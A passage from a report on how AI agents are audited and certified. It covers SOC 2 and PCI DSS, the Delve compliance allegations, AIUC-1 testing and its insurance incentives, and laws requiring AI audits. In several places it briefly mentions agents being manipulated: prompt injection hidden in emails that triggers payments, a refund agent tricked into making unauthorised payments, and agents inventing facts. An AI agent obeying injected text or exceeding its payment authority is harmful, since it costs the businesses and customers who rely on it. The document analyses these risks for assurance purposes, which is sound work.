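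An even older example is the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with insurers' money, a year after insurers sent him there to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair. It tested electrical goods and fire equipment, wrote standards for them, and later sent inspectors into factories to check that new products matched the ones it had tested.

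| | SOC 2 | PCI DSS | Early Underwriters Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | Business customers | Card companies | Fire insurers |
| Who wrote the standard | AICPA | Card companies, then their council | The laboratory |
| Who did the checking | Accounting firms | Approved assessors, or the merchant itself | The laboratory |
| Cost of refusing | Lost sales | Fines, or no card payments | Doubts from insurers and buyers |

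Underwriters Laboratories both wrote the standards and did the testing, two roles that SOC 2 keeps separate. Its first backers limited the risk of combining them, because they were insurers and had to pay for the fires that a lenient test would allow. Manufacturers' fees later replaced the insurers' money, which created a conflict of interest, but by then the laboratory had a reputation to protect.

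PCI DSS may be the more practical model for agents that handle money. A payment company could refuse to process refunds from any agent that had not passed a set test, and the shop using the agent would have to comply or switch payment companies. The payment company would have good reason to do this only if bad refunds cost it money, as card fraud costs banks and card companies.

### What the audits achieve

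Good evidence that SOC 2 prevents security breaches is hard to find. The reports are meant for customers and other knowledgeable readers, so researchers can't easily collect thousands of them to check whether companies with clean reports suffer fewer breaches. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about security use an auditor's findings to improve their controls. That is plausible, but such companies might have had good security without the audits.

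Some well-known data breaches hit companies that had passed payment card security audits. In September 2013 an assessor certified that the retailer Target met PCI DSS. About two months later, thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its systems. Heartland, a payment processor, had also passed an assessment before criminals took data from more than 100 million cards in 2008.

Visa said in 2009 that investigators had never found a breached company to be compliant at the time of the breach. This supports the standard more than the audits, because if a certified company was breached, either the assessors had missed a violation or the company had stopped complying after the audit. Either way, the certificate falsely reassured customers. The same problem arises when an AI agent's model changes after its audit.

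Even an honest SOC 2 audit can be shallow. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, told Journal of Accountancy that some firms' reports are all the same "with a different client logo". Many companies buy a report only because a contract requires one, so they may be content with the cheapest one their customer will accept. Large audit firms that lose business to cheaper rivals have a commercial reason to complain, but the AICPA shares their concern.

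### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer made a much more serious accusation against Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. The writer, who worked for one of Delve's customers, alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the start-up wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms signed them without proper checks. The writer also alleged that the start-up gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

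The main evidence was a leaked spreadsheet with links to 494 SOC 2 reports, many of them drafts. DeepDelver found the same passage about security software in 493 of them and the same grammatical mistake in 492. All 259 Type 2 reports recorded no customer departures and no significant changes in key staff during the three-month audit period. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers over that period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 590,000.

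The identical findings strongly suggest that someone copied them, but they don't show who wrote them or what the auditors did before signing. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied that the company issues reports or produces fake evidence. Delve said it gives auditors access to the evidence and a draft, and that licensed auditors then test the controls and reach their own conclusions. It also said the minutes were templates for customers to edit, and that similar wording is normal because many companies use the same controls. Shared controls could explain identical descriptions of those controls, but they are a weaker explanation for identical findings about whether customers left.

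Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, changed his tone in April. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he admitted that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, had stopped all automation that touched the audit process, and would offer every active customer a free second audit. He also said the anonymous posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and blamed an attacker who had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data. Stolen data can still be genuine, so the theft would not show whether the audits were sound.

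According to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, the start-up programme Y Combinator removed Delve, which it had backed, and Delve co-founder Selin Kocalar described the removal as "parting ways". Analytics Drift reported that no regulator had begun formal action by 4 April. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action followed, but gives little detail. Neither the removal nor a lawsuit proves the allegations.

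The risk extends to companies that did nothing dishonest. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that companies that relied on the reports may be legally liable if the reports were flawed. Delve said it had more than 1,700 customers. Sacra expects the affair to help Vanta, because Delve's customers need new audits and buyers have become warier of cheap, fast ones.

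The low price was one warning sign. DeepDelver's company was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 but paid $6,000, which also covered a second security standard and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if all the money had gone to the testers, it would have come to $30 an hour. DeepDelver admits that the company signed because it wanted to finish quickly. Like the factories in Gujarat, it had little reason to pay more for a stricter auditor.

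The AICPA has since tightened its checks on audit firms. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains the new approach to peer review, in which one accounting firm inspects another's work. A single SOC 2 audit may look sound on its own, so reviewers who see signs of trouble, such as unreasonably short deadlines, should now compare several audits, often about five, from different partners in the firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the audits broke professional standards. A certifier of agents could use the same check, and would have reason to worry if fifty different agents had the same list of minor faults.

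### What SOC 2 leaves out about agents

METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has its own SOC 2 Type 1 report, *System and Organization Controls Report*, on the security of the platform where it runs its tests. The report also shows how the three roles fit together: the AICPA wrote the criteria, the accounting firm Insight Assurance signed the opinion, and METR's list of software includes Vanta.

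An AI lab has good reason to want METR's SOC 2 report, because METR holds secrets such as the existence of unreleased models. The auditor, Insight Assurance, concluded that METR's security controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. It did not examine whether METR's tests accurately measure what a model can do.

A start-up that sells refund agents could likewise have excellent security but an agent that pays the wrong customers. Some of what auditors already examine is relevant to the agent's behaviour. Rieben writes that the existing criteria have room for checks on how a company validates its models, tracks their versions and monitors them for declining performance. An auditor could confirm that the start-up ran its forty refund cases before every release and that somebody approved the results, but the start-up could still have written forty easy cases.

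The optional processing integrity category is more relevant to the agent's work, since an auditor would check whether the system handles refunds accurately enough to meet the start-up's objectives. But the start-up sets those objectives, and the criteria don't prescribe a pass mark or list attacks the agent must withstand.

A SOC 2 report can also exclude suppliers. METR's platform runs on Amazon's cloud, and Insight Assurance assumed that Amazon's controls worked but did not test them. For a start-up's refund agent, the excluded supplier could be the model provider, such as OpenAI. OpenAI might have a clean report on the security of its servers, and the start-up might have one on its own software. Neither auditor would have checked whether GPT, following the start-up's instructions, gives a persistent customer four refunds of $100.

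The AICPA now plans to add AI to the criteria. Its draft from late October 2026 would be the first substantial rewrite since 2017, according to Fitzgerald (2026), writing for the compliance software company Secureframe. The draft adds AI risks to many of the "points of focus", which are examples of what a company should consider under each criterion. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to audits that begin on or after 31 December 2027.

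This will probably change what auditors ask more than it changes the minimum a company must do. Under the current version, a company's controls don't have to address every point of focus as long as they meet the criterion as a whole, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. If that rule stays, a company could skip a point about testing AI models and still get a clean report. The timetable is also slow for this field. If the first audits under the new criteria cover all of 2028, their reports will appear in 2029, and the agents they describe may have changed models several times by then.

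The AICPA also wants accountants to examine AI systems directly. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* argues that accountants have the credibility and skills to address AI's "trust problem", but notes that developers rarely let outsiders check their software. The AICPA has since partnered on a service that provides assurance on AI systems and agents, according to a headline in Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing Standards Board proposes changes to attestation standards*. Accountants know how to gather evidence and document an opinion, but few know how to test a refund agent by attacking it. A report covered in Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* acknowledges that accountants may need to bring in data scientists or AI engineers.

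The AICPA's rules allow accountants to judge a company against another organisation's criteria, provided the criteria are suitable and the report's readers can see them. A group that knows more about agents than the AICPA does could therefore write the standard, and accounting firms could sign the reports. AIUC-1, intended as a SOC 2 for AI agents, is one candidate for such a standard.

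## Can a company with a product to sell write the standard for AI agents?

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in San Francisco, published its AIUC-1 standard in July 2025 and earns money by certifying agents against it. Well-known software companies have since bought certificates, and the AICPA, which writes the criteria for SOC 2, has become a partner. So a company with a product to sell can write a standard that others take seriously, though there is little public evidence yet that buyers require AIUC-1.

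AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was Anthropic's first product hire. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani led insurance work at McKinsey and was chief operating officer of METR, according to Goldman (2025) in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* AIUC launched with $15 million from investors and had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to Neely (2026) in *AIUC $40m*.

### What the standard covers

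AIUC-1 has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies get certified. The requirements fall into six domains. The descriptions below follow Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), a guide from the first audit firm that AIUC approved. The questions about the refund agent are invented.

| Domain | What it covers | A question for the refund agent |
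|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks, access to data, use of data for training | Can a customer get someone else's address? |
| Security | Jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the agent reads) | Can a sentence hidden in an email trigger a payment? |
| Safety | Harmful outputs and human review of them | Does it insult an angry customer? |
| Reliability | Invented facts and unauthorised tool calls | Does it make up a refund policy, or pay more than $100? |
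| Accountability | Named owners, approvals and plans for failures | Who switches it off when it starts overpaying? |
| Society | Misuse for cyberattacks or other serious harm | Can someone get it to write hacking tools? |

Some of these requirements are stricter than others. AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it makes unauthorised tool calls. For the society domain, however, CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists controls that require a company to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse, so documentation alone may sometimes be enough.

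AIUC-1 also leaves much of the judgment to the buyer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Kvist said that the standard "doesn't exactly specify what should be done" and relies heavily on disclosure, because a hospital and a retailer accept different risks. A bank therefore has to read the report, not just the certificate, to learn how often the agent failed.

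### How an agent gets certified

Suppose a start-up chooses to submit the refund agent it sells to shops for certification. AIUC compares the start-up's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, and helps it add whatever is missing. AIUC then tests the agent with attacks based on real incidents. Finally, an outside firm audits the start-up's controls. The auditor has to review the live product's code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that does these audits.

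Schellman says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests at least every quarter. When the podcast's host guessed that prices range from five to six figures, Kvist said this was broadly correct.

The process probably makes agents safer. Kvist said that certain attacks succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and that fixes often cut such rates by 90%. That would bring 25% down to 2.5%, but a thief who could make 100 independent attempts would still have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The improvement may also be smaller against attacks that AIUC didn't try. Kvist acknowledged that when to stop testing is a judgment call that depends on how much assurance the market will pay for.

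The number of tests behind a certificate varies widely. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, reported "more than 900" for an agent it had built. KPMG's agent may have fewer ways to do harm, but the two certificates have the same name. Neither company's announcement gives the share of tests its agent passed.

AIUC has more roles than the organisations behind older certificates:

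| Job | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | AICPA | International standards bodies | AIUC |
| Attacks the agent | Nobody | Nobody | AIUC |
| Audits the controls | Accounting firm | Certification body | Approved audit firm |
| Issues the result | Accounting firm | Certification body | AIUC |
| Approves the auditors | State licensing boards | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
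| Sells related insurance | No | No | AIUC, with insurers |

Schellman (2026) confirms that AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers the audit evidence and writes a report. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes a similar role for BSI, the British standards and certification company, which audits a customer's policies, processes and other operational controls.

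### Who has adopted it?

At least eight companies have had a product certified. KPMG and ElevenLabs have announced their own certificates, and KPMG's announcement also names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certificate in May. BlackLine, which sells accounting software, did so in November, according to Bramwell (2026) in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*.

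Several of these companies claim to be the first of their kind to get the certificate. Fieldguide says it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work, KPMG the first Big Four firm, and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform". They evidently think the certificate is worth advertising, but if buyers already demanded it, rivals would have it too and a company would have less reason to boast of being first.

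AIUC-1 had one auditor, Schellman, in February 2026 and now has at least seven. The others include BSI and, according to Sensiba (2026), Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton, Mastermind and Sensiba itself, which gained full approval on 4 November. These firms have a commercial reason to promote AIUC-1, because every new certificate brings an audit fee.

AIUC also runs a consortium of security executives who advise on the standard. It grew from more than 60 members in February to more than 250 by late August. Dattani said in the podcast that risk and security leaders from companies such as JPMorgan Chase take part. Their participation shows interest, but it doesn't commit JPMorgan to rejecting agents that lack a certificate.

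The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, is one of two outside organisations that have given AIUC-1 more prominence. In June, it announced that certified companies could add an optional AIUC-1 badge to their entries in STAR, its public registry (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The alliance had helped develop AIUC-1, so it was not a neutral party.

The AICPA's support could matter more. In October it announced a joint certification with AIUC for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the existing SOC 2 and AIUC-1 products. A start-up that already needs a SOC 2 report could then add a test of its agent without starting from scratch. However, the AICPA also backed WebTrust, the seal for online shops, and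 few shops bought it.

### Does anyone require the certificate?

Dattani said in November 2025 that large companies ask sellers of AI agents for their AIUC-1 report. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he didn't name a company that refuses to buy without one. The announcements by ElevenLabs, KPMG and the Cloud Security Alliance don't name one either. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about certifications since the days of SAS 70, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the clearest reason to get certified "would be buyers asking for it". He then gives reasons to get certified even without that demand. This suggests the demand was not yet common when he wrote.

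In February 2026, ElevenLabs became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1 certification. The policy covers risks such as invented information that costs someone money, leaked data and unauthorised advice, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kvist. But AIUC helped design the policy, so it doesn't show that an independent insurer chose AIUC-1 over other evidence.

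Companies can also insure their agents without it. *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, lists several alternatives. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla has evaluated more than 500 AI systems to inform its policies, and Testudo relies on data about AI lawsuits. A technology company can also buy ordinary liability insurance with an added clause on AI, and the insurer may not test the agent.

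That could change if ordinary policies stop covering AI. AIUC's study *Underwriting the Agent Economy* found that many existing policies neither include nor exclude AI risks, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. AIUC would benefit if insurers closed this gap, but Proeve also sees most insurers narrowing their policies and adding exclusions. Companies would then need separate cover for their agents. If several insurers required AIUC-1 for that cover, it would become compulsory for many companies, much as payment card audits did.

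### The objections

Zeltser considers the certificate useful evidence that someone has tested an agent's controls, but he raises three objections.

First, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", and the seller decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The refund start-up could submit a version that only looks up orders, then sell shops a version that also makes payments. A shop that saw the certificate might assume it covered both.

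Such confusion could easily arise with ElevenLabs, whose customers have built more than three million voice agents on its platform. The company describes agents built there as "up to 75% of the way towards certification", which means they aren't certified. One customer took four weeks to get a certificate for an agent that handles property enquiries. A shop that built its refund agent on the platform would also have to go through the process before advertising a certificate of its own.

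Zeltser's second objection is that the seller chooses its auditor, as it does for SOC 2, so auditors have a reason to be lenient. But AIUC runs the technical tests itself, so the seller can't get an easier test by switching audit firms. A lenient auditor matters most in the parts of the standard that rely on documents.

Zeltser's most serious objection is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on those certificates. He cites Zack Korman, another critic, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC also accredits the auditors, who might hesitate to report that its tests were poor. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings that borrowers pay for.

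AIUC also helps fix problems, which creates another conflict of interest. If it advises the start-up to install a particular filter and the filter then fails, AIUC has to report that its own advice didn't work. Schellman stresses that it acts only as an independent assessor, never as a consultant, but that doesn't make AIUC's part of the process independent.

AIUC also has ties to the model provider Anthropic, whose co-founder Ben Mann invested in AIUC and whose deputy security chief helps shape the standard. AIUC certifies agents built on Claude and on competing models, so it could reassure buyers by publishing how often agents built on each model fail.

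But combining the roles has advantages. If a thief finds a new way to trick refund agents, AIUC can add it to its tests within a quarter, without waiting for a committee. Underwriters Laboratories also wrote the standards it tested against, but its first backers were insurers, who lost money if the tests were too easy. AIUC says its insurance business gives it the same incentive.

### Who pays when a certified agent causes a loss?

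Kvist argues that Moody's had only its reputation at stake when it rated bonds, whereas AIUC's insurance business gives it "skin in the game". If AIUC certified unsafe agents, claims would rise and it would lose money. Whether that is enough to keep it strict depends on how much of the losses it bears.

Suppose the refund start-up's agent deserves to fail, but AIUC can earn a $50,000 fee by passing it anyway. The agent would then cause an expected $400,000 in insured losses. Ignoring premiums, AIUC gains from being lax if

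$50,000 > s × $400,000

where s is the share of the losses that AIUC bears. An insurer that paid every claim itself would lose $350,000 by passing the agent. At a share of 12.5%, AIUC would break even, and at any lower share it would make money.

Traditional insurers, not AIUC, carried the risk of claims as of February 2026, according to TBPN Digest. ElevenLabs didn't name its insurers, but Proeve's article reports that AIUC's insurance is "written on Beazley paper", so Beazley, a London insurer, has to pay the claims. Dattani had said in the podcast that AIUC planned to become a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on an insurer's behalf. Its pay would depend on the insurer's profit from those policies, so AIUC would earn much less or nothing after large losses.

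So AIUC can lose its commission, but how much protection that gives depends on the contract. Suppose the expected loss of $400,000 comes from a 40% chance of a $1 million claim, and AIUC earns a $20,000 commission on each policy. If the claim costs AIUC only the commission on that policy, its expected loss is $8,000, or 2% of the total, and AIUC profits from being lax.

If one large claim wipes out AIUC's commission on all its policies, the answer depends on how many it has sold:

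| Policies sold | Commission at stake | Expected cost to AIUC | Share of the $400,000 | Does being lax pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $8,000 | 2% | Yes |
| 5 | $100,000 | $40,000 | 10% | Yes |
| 10 | $200,000 | $80,000 | 20% | No |
| 50 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | 100% | No |

Dattani said AIUC's pay depends on the profit from the insurance product as a whole. That sounds more like this second arrangement, but he gave no figures. If he meant that, AIUC will have more reason to be strict as it sells more insurance. The incentive is probably weak now, since Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability insurance "immaterial".

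AIUC has even less incentive to be strict if certified companies don't buy the insurance, because it earns the fee and has no commission to lose. Dattani suggested that some low-risk products need testing but no insurance. If only half the certified companies were insured, AIUC would need to bear an average of 25% of the losses on insured agents to have the same incentive to be strict across all its customers.

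Insurance also gives AIUC no direct reason to test carefully for harms that the policy doesn't cover. TBPN Digest reports that customers choose their top three to five risks to insure. If the refund start-up insured against leaked data but not against wrong payments, AIUC would lose no commission over the trick with four refunds of $100. The problem is greatest for the society domain, because Kvist expects private insurers to start by covering losses of millions of dollars and the government to remain responsible for catastrophes.

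AIUC has more to lose than one year's commission. Kvist said that large losses would make insurers stop working with AIUC and put it out of business. That threat is credible, because Beazley sees the claims and can demand stricter tests. But it may take Beazley years to notice a problem. If it insures 20 agents and each has a 1% chance of causing a claim in a year, there is an 82% chance of no claims that year. If lax certification doubles the risk to 2%, that chance is still 67%. A first year without claims would therefore be weak evidence that the tests were strict enough.

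Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data on AI risks. Early losses could therefore be hard to interpret, since they might come from lax certification or from the normal cost of insuring something new.

AIUC's reply is therefore right in principle, but AIUC has not yet shown that its own losses would be large enough to deter laxity. It could show this by publishing the share of losses it bears, how much commission it would lose in a bad year, and how many certified companies have bought insurance. It could also agree to repay the certification fee when a certified agent causes an insured loss. In the example, a 40% chance of repaying $50,000 would have an expected cost of $20,000. That wouldn't be enough by itself, but adding the commission at stake on five policies would raise the expected cost to $60,000, making laxity unprofitable.

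### Can test results set the price of a policy?

The insurance argument also assumes that insurers can use AIUC's tests to tell good risks from bad ones. Dattani believes they can, because AIUC's attacks show how often an agent fails and in what way, and insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a data leak or a court case. Insurers can then put both into their usual pricing models. He also suggests policies that pay a fixed sum as soon as a defined failure occurs, without waiting for a court.

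Proeve is sceptical. Policies with fixed payments work for weather because an independent station measures the wind or rain, but an agent's rate of invented facts changes with the test set, the evaluator, the model version and the business it works in. To price a policy, an insurer needs evidence that a test score predicts how often losses happen and how large they are, and he has seen no public demonstration of this. He cites a June 2026 report in which Gallagher Re, an adviser to insurers, found current AI evaluations "not fit for that purpose".

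Proeve has the stronger case for now. AIUC chooses attacks that are likely to work, so the results don't measure how often an agent will fail with ordinary customers. An insurer could still use the results to rank agents, charging more for one that fails 10% of attacks than for one that fails 1%. Claims data would eventually show whether that ranking was right.

Proeve also wants an independent organisation to do the testing, because an evaluator that earns commission on insurance may be too generous to an agent in order to sell another policy. Kvist considers a stake in the insurance an advantage, because an evaluator without one may try to please the companies that pay for its tests. Random retests by a second firm, paid for by the insurer, would help with both problems.

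### Who else could write the standard?

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main alternative for a company that wants a certificate. It covers an organisation's system for managing AI, including its policies, risk assessments and division of responsibility. An auditor would check whether the refund start-up had considered the risk of wrong payments and put someone in charge of it, but wouldn't test whether the agent could be talked into paying $400.

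ISO/IEC 42001 has the advantage of outside supervision. A national accreditation body checks each certifier, whereas AIUC approves its own auditors. *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that one such body, the Joint Accreditation System of Australia and New Zealand, had accredited only four certifiers for the standard as of September 2026. In July 2025, 19 months after the main standard, the international standards bodies also published rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, which BSI describes as the first of their kind. AIUC updates its own standard every quarter and could have revised it six times in that period.

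Many companies will probably want both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 certification. Fieldguide and KPMG had ISO 42001 certificates before they got AIUC-1, and Schellman, which sells audits for both, recommends them as a pair.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, has more authority than AIUC, but its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance, and nobody can be certified against it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests leading models and began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026. So far, NIST has influenced agent testing largely through other organisations, such as AIUC, which built the framework into AIUC-1. A Texas law also gives companies that substantially follow the framework a defence in some cases, which brings it closer than the other candidates to being a legal requirement.

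MLCommons is an industry group best known for MLPerf, a benchmark of how fast computers run AI. Chip makers quote MLPerf results when they launch products, so the group knows how to create a widely cited benchmark. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, tests how chat models respond to dangerous requests, but not whether an agent will make a forbidden payment. In 2025, MLCommons announced work on a reliability standard for agents.

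The Cloud Security Alliance has its own list of controls, the AI Controls Matrix, which companies can use to describe their safeguards in the STAR registry. If most sellers used it, buyers could compare those descriptions more easily. But listing controls doesn't show whether they work, and the alliance turned to AIUC-1 when it wanted to recognise tests of agents.

Vals AI is the candidate most like AIUC, because it also sells tests. Sacra's *Application-level AI Validation for Procurement* uses Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, to show how Vals AI's reports on whole applications could help a seller. Harvey's AIUC-1 certificate can show a law firm that someone has tried to make the product leak data or invent facts. A Vals AI report could show how well the product reviews contracts. The law firm would still have to decide what score was good enough, because a report on one application measures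 that application without setting a minimum for others.

The table compares how far each candidate has come toward being a "standard" in the four senses of the word: a common tool or format, a benchmark that people cite, a certificate that people demand, and a legal requirement.

| Candidate | Authority | Speed | Technical depth | What it has become so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A start-up, with AICPA support | Updated quarterly | Attacks the agent and audits controls | A certificate, demanded only for AIUC's own insurance |
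| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Slow | Audits management, doesn't test agents | An established certificate, with little public evidence that buyers demand it |
| NIST | US government | Slow | Guidance, plus tests of leading models | A reference in law, but not a general requirement |
| MLCommons | Industry group | Moderate | Tests chat models; agent work at an early stage | A cited benchmark for speed, not for agent safety |
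| AI Controls Matrix | Nonprofit | Moderate | Lists controls | A possible common format, with use still unclear |
| Vals AI's application reports | A start-up | Fast | Tests the whole product on realistic work | None of the four, although labs cite its model benchmarks |

The organisations with the most authority have done the least to test agents, which is why a start-up could get so far in 17 months. The AICPA could combine its authority with AIUC's testing by taking over the text of AIUC-1 and the approval of auditors, and leaving AIUC to run the tests. AIUC would then no longer set the rules for its own product. But the AICPA revises its criteria slowly, and a standard for agents needs new attacks every few months, so the AICPA would have to let a technical group update the tests between revisions of the standard.

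## Which laws require outside audits or kept test records?

The law requires very few companies to hire an outside AI auditor. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but only of the largest frontier developers (companies that train the most advanced models). The EU's AI Act will cover many more companies, but it mostly requires them to keep records and lets most of them assess their own systems. New York City already requires outside audits of hiring software, but many employers appear to ignore the rule. None of these laws would require the start-up that sells refund agents to have one audited.

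| Law | Who must comply | What the check covers | Who does it | What to keep or publish | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act's safety rules, and internal controls | Independent third party, every year | Redacted report online within 30 days; full report kept while a model is in use, plus 5 years | 1 January 2028 |
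| California SB 813 | Nobody has to hire an IVO | Risks of an AI system or model | IVOs that the state designates | IVOs report to the state every year | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Controls needed to comply with state law | Registered auditors | Auditors keep reports and evidence for 10 years | 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut pilot | Volunteers | Whether models stay within agreed limits on risk | Up to five approved IVOs | IVOs report to the state every year | July 2027 to June 2030 |
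| New York bills | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework | Outside verifier, every year | Verifier's summary online within 60 days; report kept 5 years | Proposed |
| Federal draft | Frontier developers | Catastrophic risks | Licensed IVOs, twice a year | IVOs report violations to attorneys general | Proposed |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users of AI for purposes such as hiring and lending | The Act's safety requirements | Usually the maker itself | Test reports kept 10 years, logs at least 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
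| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Large-scale risks | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Reports to the EU's AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement a year later |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Differences in selection rates by sex and race | Independent auditor, every year | Summary of results online | July 2023 |

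### What Illinois will require

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law firm also calls it the only AI law in the US with an audit requirement, but New York City also has such a law.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to have a yearly audit if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue the year before. A developer that first meets both conditions after the start date has 90 days before the requirement applies.

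These developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A refund agent that gives a thief four payments of $100 falls far outside this definition.

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and public reports, and assesses its internal controls. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons, and to delay any model that scores above 20%. The auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests and acted on the results. The Act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the tests or judge whether 20% was a sensible limit. The developer sets that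 limit, much as a company chooses its own controls for a SOC 2 report.

The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in outside experts.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's public documents, but the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The Act requires the developer to keep the report but doesn't require anyone to keep the evidence behind it. If someone challenged the audit three years later, the auditor might have little evidence of how it reached its conclusions.

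The developer must publish a summary of the report and a copy with trade secrets and security-sensitive details removed within 30 days of receiving it. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. DLA Piper points out that the state has no explicit right to see the full version. By contrast, SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have let California's attorney general read the unredacted report on request.

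A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is only 0.2% of that, so it would probably worry more about bad publicity.

### California regulates the auditors

Newsom signed two laws about AI audits on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires an AI company to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements".

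The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants will have to describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise and conflicts of interest. An IVO can accept payment at market rates from a company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This condition doesn't stop a company from taking its next audit to a more lenient IVO.

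Companies might hire an IVO to get an audit they could use as evidence in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose the refund agent pays thieves and a shop sues the start-up that sold it. The start-up could present its audit as evidence that it took care, and the shop could answer that the audit covered an older version of the agent.

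That is a modest benefit, and a court might have considered the audit anyway. If an audit lowered the start-up's chance of losing a $1 million case from 50% to 45%, it would save an average of $50,000 per lawsuit. But if the start-up had only a 5% chance of facing such a lawsuit, the audit's legal protection would be worth $2,500. The start-up would need another reason to pay for an audit, such as a customer or insurer that asked to see one.

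The second law, AB 1405, may affect sellers of AI tests more, although it takes effect later. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A company can still sell testing software without registering.

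A registered auditor must give the client a signed report on the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the evidence. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, so they couldn't rely on a test tool that deletes its data after two weeks.

AB 1405 also prohibits auditors from checking their own work. AIUC, for example, helps customers add missing safeguards before it tests them. If it had designed a filter for the refund agent, it couldn't conduct a covered audit of that filter. It could still issue its private certificate, as long as the work didn't amount to an audit of compliance with state law.

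Accounting firms can comply more easily. They must also register, but the state treats them as meeting its independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's rules, including those of the AICPA. A testing company without an accounting licence must design its procedures to meet the state's listed requirements.

### Which state was first?

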